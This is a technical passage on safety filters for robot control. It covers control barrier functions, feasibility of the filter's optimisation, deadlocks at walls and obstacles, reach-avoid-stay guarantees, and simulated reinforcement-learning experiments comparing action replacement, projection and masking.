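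#### Keeping the set from becoming empty

Parwana and colleagues add a barrier inequality that limits how fast the volume of the safe action set may shrink, so the robot tends to avoid states in which no safe actions remain. They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal near moving people and prohibited zones. Each run ended after 7 seconds or when the program became infeasible. With the ordinary filter, runs lasted 1.3 to 1.7 seconds on average, depending on the scenario. With the added inequality, they lasted 1.9 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the scenario and the gain. Many runs still ended early, so the added inequality does not guarantee that the program stays feasible.

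In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues work out when a permitted action exists for linear robot models with flat-sided safe sets. In this setting, each barrier inequality limits the action along a fixed direction. Constraints that share a direction combine into one interval, from the strictest lower limit to the strictest upper limit. Suppose the directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. Without motor limits, a permitted action exists exactly when every interval's lower end is at or below its upper end. With motor limits, the intervals must also overlap with what the motors can deliver. In an aircraft example, upper and lower limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load give six constraints but only two directions, so the filter needs to check only two intervals.

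Mousavi and colleagues also examine which gains keep the program feasible. One of their examples resembles the robot at the wall, with distance d, approach speed v and a maximum deceleration of 2. The safe set requires v ≤ d, among other limits, and the gain for this constraint is 1. At d = 3 and v = 2.8, the robot is inside the set, but the filter requires a deceleration of at least 2.6, which exceeds the maximum of 2.

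Raising the gain γ reduces the required braking inside the safe set, but not on its edge. The barrier inequality requires a deceleration of at least v − γ(d − v), so γ = 4 would lower the requirement to 2. On the edge, where v = d, the γ term is zero, and any speed above 2 still requires more deceleration than the brakes can deliver. Mousavi and colleagues prove that raising the last gain in a high-order barrier never tightens the constraint inside the set, and they give a test for obstructions that no choice of that gain can remove. For a bounded set with flat sides, the test only has to check the corners.

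This method, like Xiao and Belta's, uses a smaller safe set, which it gets by halving the first gain of the barriers that limit the robot's position. The program then stays feasible throughout that set if all constraints share a last gain of at least 7/19.

Other designs also address feasibility in advance. *SC3BF* (2026) proves that its barrier for avoiding moving obstacles has parameters that keep the program feasible in every safe state, whatever the bounds on the vehicle's speed and inputs. In *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou (2022) let engineers design several barriers one at a time by assuming tighter input limits for each. They give conditions for the barriers to be jointly feasible, but warn that a controller with several constraints may still become infeasible at some points.

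### Why volume is a poor measure of useful freedom

The permitted share can fall even as the set of permitted actions grows. If the planar robot's top speed rises from 1 to 2 metres per second, the share at half a metre drops from 80% to 66%. Every velocity that was permitted before is still permitted, and the permitted area more than triples.

Volume also gives every action the same weight. If the goal lies straight ahead behind a pillar, the 20% that the filter removes at half a metre includes the velocity the task policy would output, while the remaining 80% includes many velocities that lead away from the goal. In the narrow corridor, the permitted share of the volume is zero, but the robot can still do everything its task requires.

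A large set of safe actions now does not ensure a large set later. Parwana and colleagues computed the safe action sets of a simulated car among three obstacles. In some states the set was not empty, but the car could not keep it from becoming empty later. A filter that measures only the set's current volume would not detect this.

A more informative measure is the share of safe actions that a filter refuses, because it excludes the actions that any filter should block. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports this share for learned filters that work from a neural network's compressed description of a scene. At a setting meant to let through 2% of hazards, a filter using one such description refused 26% to 34% of safe actions in most calibration runs. A filter using a description designed for safety refused 14% to 18%. This measure requires knowing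 which actions are safe, and it also gives a useless safe action the same weight as one the task depends on.

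## Why safe actions can leave the task undone

A filter can permit almost every action and still leave the task undone, because it doesn't choose among the permitted actions. Even a perfect filter never changes a safe action, so errors in the task remain. A filter can also cause a deadlock, stopping a robot that was on its way to the goal, because it corrects unsafe actions one moment at a time.

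### Safe policies pass through unchanged

Let A(x) be the safe action set in state x, and let φ(x, u) be the action the filter returns when the task policy proposes u. In every state of the maximal safe set, the perfect filter described earlier satisfies

φ(x, u) ∈ A(x) for every u, and
φ(x, u) = u whenever u ∈ A(x).

The second line implies that if a task policy proposes only safe actions, it controls the robot exactly as it would without the filter. So if the robot fails at its task without the filter, it also fails with it.

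A safety filter depends on the robot's model and the failure set, neither of which includes the task. Even a perfect filter therefore cannot improve a policy that is already safe, and it does not correct any error that isn't a listed failure.

Suppose a delivery robot should bring a parcel to room 12, and its failure set contains every collision. One faulty policy leaves the robot at its charging station. Another drives it carefully to room 21. A third takes it to room 12 with someone else's parcel. The filter passes every command in all three cases.

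If the state includes the order, designers can add "handing over a parcel in the wrong room" to the failure set. A later section covers filters that take such rules from a spoken or written instruction. But the robot that never leaves its charging station is a different problem. A safety requirement forbids an event, so any violation happens at a definite moment. *Liveness* requires that something eventually happens, and we can't prove that it won't, however long we watch, because a robot that has waited for an hour may still set off.

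*No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (Xue and Figueroa, 2026) defines liveness as eventually making progress towards the goal and achieving it. Reis and colleagues use a stricter definition, asymptotic stability, which also requires a robot that starts near the goal to stay near it.

A deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Suppose the parcel must arrive within 10 minutes and the drive takes 4. If the state includes a clock, "undelivered after 10 minutes" can be treated like any other failure state. The maximal safe set then contains only the states from which the robot can still arrive on time. A perfect filter would let the robot idle for 6 minutes and then force it to drive. However, to compute this set, the designers must work out how to deliver the parcel from every state, which is the problem the task policy was meant to solve.

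### What a learner can achieve behind a filter

The argument so far concerns a fixed policy, but a robot can also learn while the filter is running. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, from October 2025, proves that a perfect filter does not limit how well such a robot can perform, contrary to what many researchers have assumed.

The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent may propose any action u, but the robot carries out φ(x, u) and the agent receives the reward for that action. The agent maximises its *return*, the sum of its future rewards, in which each later step counts less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Let J(x) be the best expected return from state x. It satisfies

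J(x) = max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[J(x′)] },

where r is the reward, E denotes the average over chance events and x′ is the next state.

As u runs through all actions, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones. It never leaves A(x), and it can return any action in A(x) because the filter passes safe proposals unchanged. The equation is therefore the same as

J(x) = max over u ∈ A(x) of { r(x, u) + γ E[J(x′)] },

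which describes the best return any safe policy can achieve. The equation has only one bounded solution, so the two returns are equal. If the agent comes within ε of the best return behind the filter, the filtered robot also comes within ε of the best safe policy.

This is a strong reply to the complaint that safety costs performance, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The filter is perfect and does not change over time. If it permits only some of the safe actions, the maximum runs over that smaller set, and the agent can at most find the best policy within it.
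- Training starts inside the maximal safe set, and the robot later runs with the same filter.
- Rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the environment's behaviour changes over time. People who learn to step around the robot would violate this.
- The learning algorithm converges. The theorem carries existing convergence results over to the filtered environment, provided that the agent still explores enough there. It doesn't say how long this takes.

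The paper's experiments, which a later section describes, use approximate filters.

The filter must stay in place after training because even a policy that is optimal with the filter may crash without it. If the filter turns a dangerous proposal into the best safe action, the agent receives the same reward as if it had proposed that action itself, so the reward does not discourage dangerous proposals.

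The theorem also defines success entirely by the reward. Suppose the delivery robot receives 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 0.08 points for each step it drives, and the trip takes 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the delivery is worth 3.7 points at the start and driving loses 5.1, so the best safe policy is to stay at the charging station. With γ = 0.999, the delivery is worth 9.1 and driving loses 7.6, so the best safe policy is to deliver the parcel. The theorem holds in both cases. If the reward is the same for any parcel, the best policy may deliver the wrong one. The filter makes it safe to search for a good policy, but the reward and the learner determine whether the robot does what its user wants.

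### How a filter stops a robot at a wall

A robot often runs a policy that wasn't trained with the filter in place, such as a simple controller that drives straight towards the goal. If an obstacle is in the way, the filter has to change the policy's unsafe commands, and whether the robot reaches the goal then depends on those changes.

Suppose a wall 4 metres wide and half a metre thick stands between the robot and its goal, with its front face 1 metre from the goal. Let p be the robot's distance from the goal measured at right angles to the wall, and q its sideways offset from the goal. The robot sets its velocity directly. The task policy commands ṗ = −p and q̇ = −q, which takes it straight to the goal and slows it down on arrival. With h = p − 1, the barrier inequality is

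ṗ ≥ −α(p − 1).

The sideways velocity doesn't appear in the safety constraint, so the filter leaves that part of the command unchanged. If the robot starts at p = 3 and q = 1 with a gain of 1, it approaches the wall while sliding towards the middle. After 5 seconds it is less than 2 centimetres from the point directly opposite the goal, where it remains. If someone pushes it half a metre along the wall, it comes back. A free path exists around either end of the wall, but to take it the robot would first have to move away from the goal's centre line, and the task policy never commands that.

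Now replace the wall with a round pillar of radius 1 metre whose centre is 3 metres from the goal. The point on the pillar furthest from the goal is again a stuck point, because the command there points straight into the pillar. But if the robot touches the pillar at an angle θ away from that point, it slides around at the rate

θ̇ = 3 sin θ.

Any small offset therefore grows. A robot that starts 1 centimetre to the side gets a quarter of the way around the pillar in about 1.8 seconds. Xue and Figueroa prove that a robot of this kind stops at the edge if its command keeps pointing straight into the obstacle. With the pillar, this happens on only one line of approach, and a small sideways push frees the robot.

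Whether the robot stays stuck depends on the shape of the edge. For a policy that heads straight to the goal, the stuck point is unstable if the edge there curves more tightly than a circle centered on the goal and passing through the same point. A flat wall doesn't curve, so the robot stays stuck against it.

A robot can get stuck more easily in a corner than at a single wall. If two walls meet in front of the goal, the filter can cancel both components of the command, so the robot can stop for a range of command directions instead of just one. Under the general condition that Reis and colleagues give for several barriers, the robot is stuck where the edges meet if pushes away from those edges can exactly balance the motion commanded by the task policy.

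### Whether another barrier function helps

Engineers call such a point an *undesired equilibrium*: a state other than the goal in which the filtered robot stands still. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, work out where these states are when the task policy would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter. Let F(x) be the robot's motion under the task policy alone. For a filter that picks the nearest permitted action, a state is an undesired equilibrium exactly if

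h(x) = 0 and F(x) = −c g(x)g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some c > 0.

The term on the right, without its minus sign, is the direction in which the filter can push the robot away from the edge. The equation therefore holds when the filter's push exactly cancels the robot's motion.

When the robot stands still, h doesn't change, so ḣ = 0. The task policy alone would keep the robot moving, so the filter must be correcting the command. When it does, the barrier inequality holds with equality, so ḣ = −α(h). Therefore α(h) = 0, and h must be zero.

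Choosing another barrier function for the same safe set doesn't move these points, and neither does changing α. Within a broad class of barrier functions, the choice doesn't change the points' stability either. In the wall example, a higher gain only brings the robot to its stuck point faster.

Changing the safe set can help. If the filter treats the wall as part of a large disc, the remaining stuck point is unstable, as with the pillar. But the disc has to cover the whole wall without covering the goal, which requires a radius of more than 4.25 metres. The robot would lose access to about 57 square metres of floor, although the wall occupies only 2 square metres.

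For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues can also count the stuck points. They assume that each is either stable or a *saddle*, which attracts the robot from some directions and repels it in others. If the unsafe region is bounded and in one piece, there is always one more saddle than stable points, so the total is odd. The pillar's only stuck point is a saddle. The wall, with its corners slightly rounded, has three stuck points: the stable one opposite the goal and a saddle at each front corner. If the safe set is bounded, there are equal numbers of saddles and stable points, possibly none of either.

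A filter with a continuous output can't eliminate the last saddle. A robot approaching the pillar slightly to the left of centre should pass on the left, and one slightly to the right should pass on the right. If the command changes continuously between these cases, there must be a state in between from which the robot goes neither way. Xue and Figueroa cite a general result that smooth motion fields of this kind have at least one such point per obstacle. Almost no starting position leads to the saddle, so in practice it matters much less than the trap at the wall.

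### Robots that keep moving but never arrive

A filtered robot can also fail without ever standing still. Take a simplified balancing robot with tilt z and a correcting motion y that its motor can change:

ż = z + y, ẏ = u.

Without correction, the tilt z grows. The task policy u = −5z − 3y returns both z and y to zero, but a filter that enforces y ≥ −1, perhaps because of a speed limit, can prevent this. At z = 2 and y = −1, the tilt still increases at a rate of 1, and it increases faster as z grows. No controller that obeys the limit can bring the tilt back once it exceeds 1. At z = 1 and y = −1, the robot is stuck, and from just above that point its tilt grows without bound in this model.

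The filter has worked as designed, because y never falls below −1, but the designers didn't list falling over as a failure. If they had, the states with too much tilt would have been outside the maximal safe set, and a filter based on that set would have intervened much earlier.

Control engineers can detect this problem with a *minimum-phase* condition. They hold the constrained quantity at its limit, and if the rest of the system settles, the system is minimum phase. In the example, fixing y at −1 leaves ż = z − 1, so any deviation from z = 1 grows, and the system isn't minimum phase.

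*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) makes this precise for linear systems with one flat constraint. The remaining motion has characteristic growth rates, called invariant zeros. If one of them is a positive real number, some trajectories of the filtered system go to infinity. If all have negative real parts, and the filtered and unfiltered motions meet a further compatibility condition, the system converges to the goal exponentially from every state. Some cases remain open, such as a pair of complex growth rates with positive real part, for which one of the paper's examples converges and another goes to infinity.

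If the system has a single input, neither the gains nor the task policy can change these growth rates, so the only options are to change the constraint or add another input. For the cases that a task policy can fix, Mestres and colleagues show how to search for one with standard optimisation software. They simulate a mid-size aircraft whose roll rate must stay below 0.4 radians per second, using a controller that meets their conditions. This approach removes no action from the permitted set, but engineers can no longer design the task policy independently of the filter.

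Robots can also circle forever, and with some task policies even a round obstacle can trap them. In a three-dimensional example from the 2025 paper, a ball of radius 1 is centred 2 units from the goal. The task policy pulls the robot towards the line through the goal and the ball's centre six times as strongly as it pulls the robot along that line, and also turns the robot around the line. One trajectory circles on the far side of the ball about once every 6.3 seconds, whatever the barrier function. The example's equations show that a robot slightly further from the line than this trajectory slips past the ball, while one slightly closer slides to the far end of the ball and stops there permanently.

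With only two state variables, a large enough gain rules out such loops, but that gain may be too high for a real controller. In the earlier calculation, a robot that updates its velocity every tenth of a second could use a gain of at most 10.

### Requiring progress with a Lyapunov function

The most obvious remedy is to add progress to the filter's conditions. A *control Lyapunov function* L(x) is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and in every state some action makes it fall fast enough. The progress condition is

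L̇ ≤ −cL,

where the engineer chooses the function L and the rate c. If the robot satisfies this at all times, L falls towards zero and the robot converges to the goal.

The condition can remove a large part of the permitted set. Suppose L is half the squared distance to the goal, c is 0.5 per second and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second. Two metres from the goal, the robot must approach it at at least 0.5 metres per second, which leaves about 20% of its possible velocities. More than 4 metres away, the robot cannot move fast enough to meet the condition.

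At the wall, the progress condition requires the robot to approach the goal at 0.25 metres per second or more, but the barrier inequality forbids any approach, so no action satisfies both. Engineers therefore usually relax the progress condition to L̇ ≤ −cL + δ, where δ is the slack variable described earlier. The program then has a solution whenever the barrier constraints alone permit an action, but the robot can stand at the wall indefinitely while the program incurs the penalty on δ.

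Reis and colleagues show that the relaxed program can create stuck points even away from any obstacle. Suppose wind pushes a robot on a line away from its goal at 1 metre per second, c is 1 per second, and the program minimises half the squared command plus half the square of δ times a penalty weight. By their condition, the robot comes to rest where the cube of its distance from the goal, in metres, equals 2 divided by that weight. It stops 27 centimetres short with a weight of 100 and 13 centimetres short with a weight of 1,000. A pure safety filter with a task policy that reaches the goal has no stuck points of this kind.

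A better L would remove the conflict at the wall. As the robot goes around the wall, its straight-line distance from the goal has to grow from 1 metre to about 2.2 metres before it can shrink, while the length of the shortest free path to the goal falls throughout, from about 4.6 metres to zero. An engineer who knows the whole floor plan could use that length as L. But calculating it amounts to planning the route, and the robot has to recalculate it if it discovers or loses obstacles on the way.

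### Guiding the robot sideways

Xue and Figueroa propose *modulated barriers*, which keep the barrier inequality and add a condition on the robot's motion along the edge of the obstacle. They take the idea from an older technique that reshapes the task policy's velocity near obstacles. For a robot that sets its velocity directly among stationary obstacles, the plain version of that technique is equivalent to a barrier filter and has the same stuck points, so the improvement comes from the component of motion along the edge.

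One version requires each obstacle to be star-shaped, meaning that it contains a *reference point* from which a straight line in any direction crosses the edge exactly once. The filter then uses the directions from the robot to the goal and to the reference point to set how the robot must move around the obstacle. If the reference point is at the centre of the example wall, the filtered motion close to the stuck point changes from q̇ = −q to q̇ = 3q. The stuck point becomes unstable, so a small push sends the robot around the wall.

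The added condition is an equation, so in the plane it reduces the permitted velocities to part of a line. With tight motor limits or several obstacles, there may be no permitted velocity left. Xue and Figueroa therefore also offer a relaxed version with a penalty, which has a solution whenever the ordinary filter does. Their convergence theorem covers the strict version. For one star-shaped obstacle, it guarantees that the robot reaches the goal from every start except those across the obstacle from the goal and exactly in line with the goal and the reference point. The theorem also assumes that the strict program always has a solution and that the task policy doesn't turn the robot back while it is going around the obstacle.

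Many obstacles aren't star-shaped. Inside a C-shaped one, a robot may move back and forth near the edge forever, which Xue and Figueroa call dysfunctional circulation. Their other version handles such shapes by simulating several paths along the edge and choosing the one that stays closest to the goal overall. In the plane, it simulates at least one path in each direction. While the obstacle blocks the direct line to the goal, the robot must move in the chosen direction at or above a speed that the engineer sets. Choosing a direction also avoids the saddle point that a smooth controller can't avoid, because the robot commits to left or right instead of blending the two.

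At the edge of the wall, the ordinary filter permits half of the velocity disc. Requiring a sideways speed of at least half the robot's top speed leaves about 10% of the disc, but these velocities take the robot to the end of the wall. A higher minimum speed reduces the permitted set further. The method guarantees that no undesired equilibria remain and, under further conditions, that the robot converges to the goal. This guarantee again assumes that the program always has a solution, that the robot can be treated as a point, and that the robot knows the nearby obstacles accurately. Xue and Figueroa don't claim that the method can replace a route planner in a maze.

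When a crowd is moving, a robot that chooses its direction from people's current positions may follow the crowd instead of getting past it. The filter therefore includes each person's predicted motion when it simulates the robot's possible paths.

### Reaching the goal and staying there

Designers can also build the goal into the set itself by choosing a *target set*, such as the area in front of room 12. A policy satisfies *reach-avoid-stay* if the robot enters the target set in finite time, never enters the failure set, and eventually stays in the target set for good.

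In a finite model, the calculation resembles the one for shields but runs outwards from the target. It starts with the largest part of the target set in which the robot can stay for ever. It then adds every state from which some action is certain to lead into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The number of the round in which a state is added is the number of steps the robot needs to reach the starting set from there.

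Suppose the earlier grid robot, with distances 0 to 4 from an edge and speeds 0 to 2, is meant to stop at distance 0. It can do so within 4 steps from any of the 14 states in its maximal safe set. But a filter that only keeps the robot inside this set still permits all 33 state-action pairs of the ordinary shield, including those that let the robot wait at distance 4 for ever. If every action must also reduce the number of steps still needed, 19 pairs remain and the robot is certain to arrive. A deadline is less strict. With 10 steps available, a robot at rest at distance 4 may wait for 6 of them before it has to move.

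The reach-avoid-stay set can be much smaller than the maximal safe set. In an example by Mestres and colleagues, the position x₁ changes at the rate −x₂ and the goal is at zero. For positions between −2 and −1, the safe set allows only x₂ ≥ 0, so the position can't increase toward the goal. A robot in this stretch can stay safe forever, but no safe policy can bring it to the goal. The filter doesn't cause this failure, and sideways guidance wouldn't fix it.

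A Lyapunov function L can define such a set directly. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the safe set contains exactly the states where L is below a fixed value, and the task policy always decreases L, then the filter never intervenes and the robot always converges to the goal. For the robot at the wall, with the straight-line L, the largest such set is a disc of half a metre around the goal. This disc excludes every state on the far side of the wall, where the robot needs help.

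Reach-avoid-stay gives the strongest guarantee of these remedies, since the robot arrives from every state in the set if the model is correct and the filter enforces progress. Its drawback is that the filter now depends on the task. Designers can compute a maximal safe set once and use it for every delivery, but they need a new reach-avoid-stay set for each new address. The guarantee also covers only the target they enter, so if the order lists the wrong room, the filter will make sure that the parcel arrives there.

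## Simulation experiments with learning agents

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a robot that learns behind a perfect filter can do as well as the best safe policy. It also tests this result under practical conditions, where the filter is an approximation, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the learning algorithm may settle on a mediocre policy. The tests use Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods.

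### A simulated car behind two filters

The robot is a small car whose policy sets the torque on each of its two driven wheels. It learns two tasks inside a square wall:

- In *Goal*, the car earns reward for getting closer to a fixed target and a bonus for reaching it. It fails if it crosses the wall or touches one of four pillars.
- In *Circle*, the car earns reward for driving fast around a circle and staying close to its line. It fails only if it crosses the wall.

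The car's sensors supply 72 readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid calculation, so neural networks are trained on simulated driving to provide a value function and a fallback policy. The *value filter* uses only the learned value. The *rollout filter* uses the simulated fallback check described earlier, which allows up to 100 steps to bring the car almost to a standstill. Because of this check, its guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the networks.

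Both filtered agents learn with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The experiment compares them with an unfiltered SAC agent, whose episode ends at the first failure so that it loses all later reward, and with *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost of failures within a set limit. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

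| Method | Failures in training | Final return, Goal | Final return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None | About equal to unfiltered SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About equal to unfiltered SAC | About equal to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, unfiltered | Most in Circle, second most in Goal | About equal to both filtered agents | Below the rollout filter |
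| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower | Close to nothing |

With much longer training, CPO caught up with the others in Goal. In Circle, it matched unfiltered SAC but stayed below the agent with the rollout filter.

The rollout filter also made learning much faster in Circle, but not noticeably in Goal. According to the paper, an agent trying to move fast in Circle keeps running into the wall, so the filter eliminates many wasted attempts; in Goal, the shortest path is often clear, which leaves the filter less to prevent.

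These results fit the theorem but provide little evidence about how permissive a filter has to be. The rollout filter beat the value filter in Circle, but the paper doesn't report what share of safe actions either filter refused. The filters also differ in accuracy, since the value filter allowed some failures. For the value filter, the researchers tried several safety thresholds and kept those with the highest return and the fewest failures. The paper omits the results at stricter thresholds, which could have shown how performance declines as the safe set shrinks. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that a well-tuned approximate filter need not reduce return on tasks like these.

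"No failures in training" also covers only the period after the filter was finished. Before task training began, the fallback policy had practised for 2 million steps in the simulator, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy.

### Three ways to impose a safe action set

Both filters override an unsafe command with the fallback policy's command, which is only one of several options. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 47 earlier studies by how they change the agent's actions. In the earlier wall example, the policy proposes an acceleration of −1 at 1.2 metres, where the robot may use only the part of its range from 0 to 2. The three types handle this differently:

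- *Action replacement* substitutes a permitted action that need not resemble the proposal. This can be a random draw between 0 and 2 or a fail-safe action such as full braking.
- *Action projection* picks the nearest permitted action, here 0, as control barrier filters usually do.
- *Action masking* prevents the agent from choosing an unsafe action in the first place. One version squeezes the full range onto the permitted one. Since −1 is a quarter of the way from −2 to 2, it becomes 0.5, a quarter of the way from 0 to 2.

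If the agent chooses from a list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others. For example, a policy might lower the agent's speed with a probability of 20%, keep it with 30% and raise it with 50%. If raising it is unsafe, the masked policy lowers it with a probability of 40% and keeps it with 60%.

Squeezing the range also changes proposals that were already safe. In the example, a proposal of 0 becomes 1, although 0 was permitted. Adding such a mask to a trained policy can therefore change its behavior. An agent that trains with the mask from the start loses nothing, because it can still reach every permitted action.

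The method also affects what the agent can learn from its mistakes. With projection, the proposals −2, −1 and −0.1 all lead to an acceleration of 0 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that −0.1 was closer to the permitted range. It also tries the action at the edge of that range far more often than those inside it. Random replacement spreads the attempts over the whole range, but the robot then follows its policy less closely.

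*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines whether the learning algorithm should treat the projection as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The algorithm needs no changes if the projection is part of the environment. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm's calculations have to include it, but this doesn't necessarily restore the missing information. In the wall example, a small change to a proposed action of −1 still leaves the executed action at 0, so the calculation gives no direction for improvement.

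### The quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor had to hover at a given point despite random disturbances. All methods used the same safe set, so any difference in results came from how they changed the actions. The researchers used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each.

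The table gives the average reward of three of the algorithms on the quadrotor after training. Values closer to zero are better. TD3 and PPO are widely used, and PPO appears twice, once with a continuous range of commands and once with a short list of commands.

| Algorithm | No filter (violation rate) | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 (95%) | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
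| PPO, continuous | −0.86 (94%) | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of commands | −0.11 (0%) | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

None of the three methods allowed a violation. Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned the highest reward during training, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it partly because it is easy to implement. But masking did best with TD3 and projection with continuous PPO, and results often varied a good deal within a single setting, so the experiments are a weak basis for preferring one method in general.

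Projection had to intervene more often than random replacement, and this was the more consistent finding. With SAC, projection changed 52% of the commands and random replacement changed 5%. The wall example suggests why. Projection makes the robot coast for a tenth of a second from 1.2 metres, which brings it to the edge of the safe set, where only full braking is permitted. A random draw brakes at 1 metre per second squared on average, which leaves about 10 centimetres to spare. On the quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues also found that projection left hardly any safe actions after a few unsafe proposals in a row, and small rounding errors could then make the optimisation problem unsolvable.

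The large gains over the unfiltered agents may not carry over to other tasks. The quadrotor's task is to stay near a point, and its safe set is a bounded region around that point, so a filter that keeps it in this region also accomplishes much of the task. A filter would not help a delivery robot choose between rooms 12 and 21, because the robot's safe set contains both.

#### What the agent learns from a correction

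When the filter changes an action, the learning algorithm can credit the reward to the proposed action, credit it to the executed action, or subtract a penalty and credit the result to the proposed action. The penalty worked best on average. With PPO choosing from a list of actions, it raised the reward under projection from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of changed actions from 46% to 2%. With TD3 and random replacement, however, the reward fell slightly, from −0.19 to −0.21.

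With a perfect filter, such a penalty doesn't lower the best return the agent can achieve, because the best safe policy proposes only safe actions. The agent is penalized only when the filter has to correct it, which gives it a reason to stop proposing dangerous actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that penalties may need careful tuning in other settings, since an agent can learn to exploit a badly designed reward.

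Crediting the executed action worked badly with PPO, although it sounds more accurate. Under random replacement, the version with a list of commands scored only −0.42, and the filter still changed 82% of its commands. PPO assumes that its data come from its own current policy, and actions that the filter draws at random violate this assumption.

In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues noted that there was little theory on whether agents trained in these ways converge to a good policy. The 2025 theorem resolves this question only for perfect filters. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a car with a very restrictive filter may stand at the roadside forever.

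### Masks for continuous actions

The simplest continuous mask requires the permitted actions to form a box, with a separate range for each component. This often fits badly. A planar quadrotor climbs according to the sum of its two thrust commands and turns according to their difference, so the safe range of one command depends on the other. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to other convex sets, in particular *zonotopes*. A zonotope consists of all points

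c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g determine the shape. Two vectors in the plane give a parallelogram, and additional vectors give shapes with more sides.

Stolz and colleagues propose three masks:

- The *ray mask* moves each action towards the centre of the permitted set, in proportion to the room available in that direction. In the wall example, the centre is 1. From there it is 3 units to the end of the full range at −2, but only 1 unit to the end of the permitted range at 0. The mask divides distances on this side by three, so a proposal of −1 becomes 0.33.
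- The *generator mask* lets the agent choose the numbers β instead of the action itself. Any choice gives a permitted action.
- The *distributional mask* keeps the policy's probabilities inside the permitted set and sets them to zero outside, then draws an action by a random walk through the set.

The experiments used PPO to test the masks on four simulated tasks. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. Two tasks require a quadrotor to hover, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot has to walk without exceeding a limit on the combined strength of its six joint commands. The table shows each trained model's average return over ten runs after training.

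| | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted share of actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No restriction | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Agents with a mask started with higher rewards and learned faster than unrestricted agents. On the planar quadrotor, three of the ten unrestricted runs never converged, and on the 3D quadrotor the unrestricted agent learned nothing useful. But random replacement did about as well as the masks on both quadrotors, so restricting the agent's actions evidently mattered more there than how the restriction was enforced.

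The unrestricted agent's score of 1 in Walker2D is a little misleading because the simulation ended an episode whenever a command exceeded the power limit. Over 92% of possible commands exceed it, so the agent had almost no chance to practise walking. Stolz and colleagues also trained an agent without the limit. It did slightly better than the agent with the ray mask, but almost always used forbidden commands. The mask thus helped the robot learn to walk within the limit.

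Masks also add computing time. In Walker2D, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as unrestricted PPO, and training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out. In the later Safety Gymnasium experiments, filtering sped up learning far more in Circle than in Goal, which suggests that savings in training steps also depend on the task.

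### Unsafe actions and useless actions

Stolz and colleagues call the permitted actions *relevant* rather than safe. An action can be irrelevant because it is physically impossible, because a rule forbids it, or because it obviously doesn't help with the task. For example, video game agents often train without the option to attack when no opponent is within reach, because exploring that action would be harmless but waste time.

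In Seeker and the quadrotor tasks, the relevant actions were the same as the safe actions, but the two sets can differ widely. For the earlier grid robot, requiring steady progress removed 14 of the 33 state-action pairs that the shield permitted, and all 14 were safe. A small permitted set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robot's surroundings are dangerous.

In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) deliberately combine the two kinds of restriction in a shield that blocks both unsafe actions and *non-permissible* ones, which can never lead to the best possible return. The method requires designers to give unsafe actions the lowest reward and end the episode when one occurs. An unsafe action can then never be part of an optimal policy, so it is also non-permissible.

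The designers write the rules by hand. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. Once the pole leans more than 3 degrees and is still falling, the shield forbids pushing the cart in the direction opposite to the lean. In a driving simulator, the shield forbids steering further right once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to its right edge, and likewise on the left. In the game FlappyBird, the bird has to flap when it is below the gap between two pipes and may not flap when it is above the gap.

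With these rules, the CartPole agent learned the task in 200 episodes, while an agent without a shield hadn't finished learning after 500. The driving agent needed 40 episodes, while the unshielded one struggled to find any solution. The difference was smaller in FlappyBird, where the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one 1,750.

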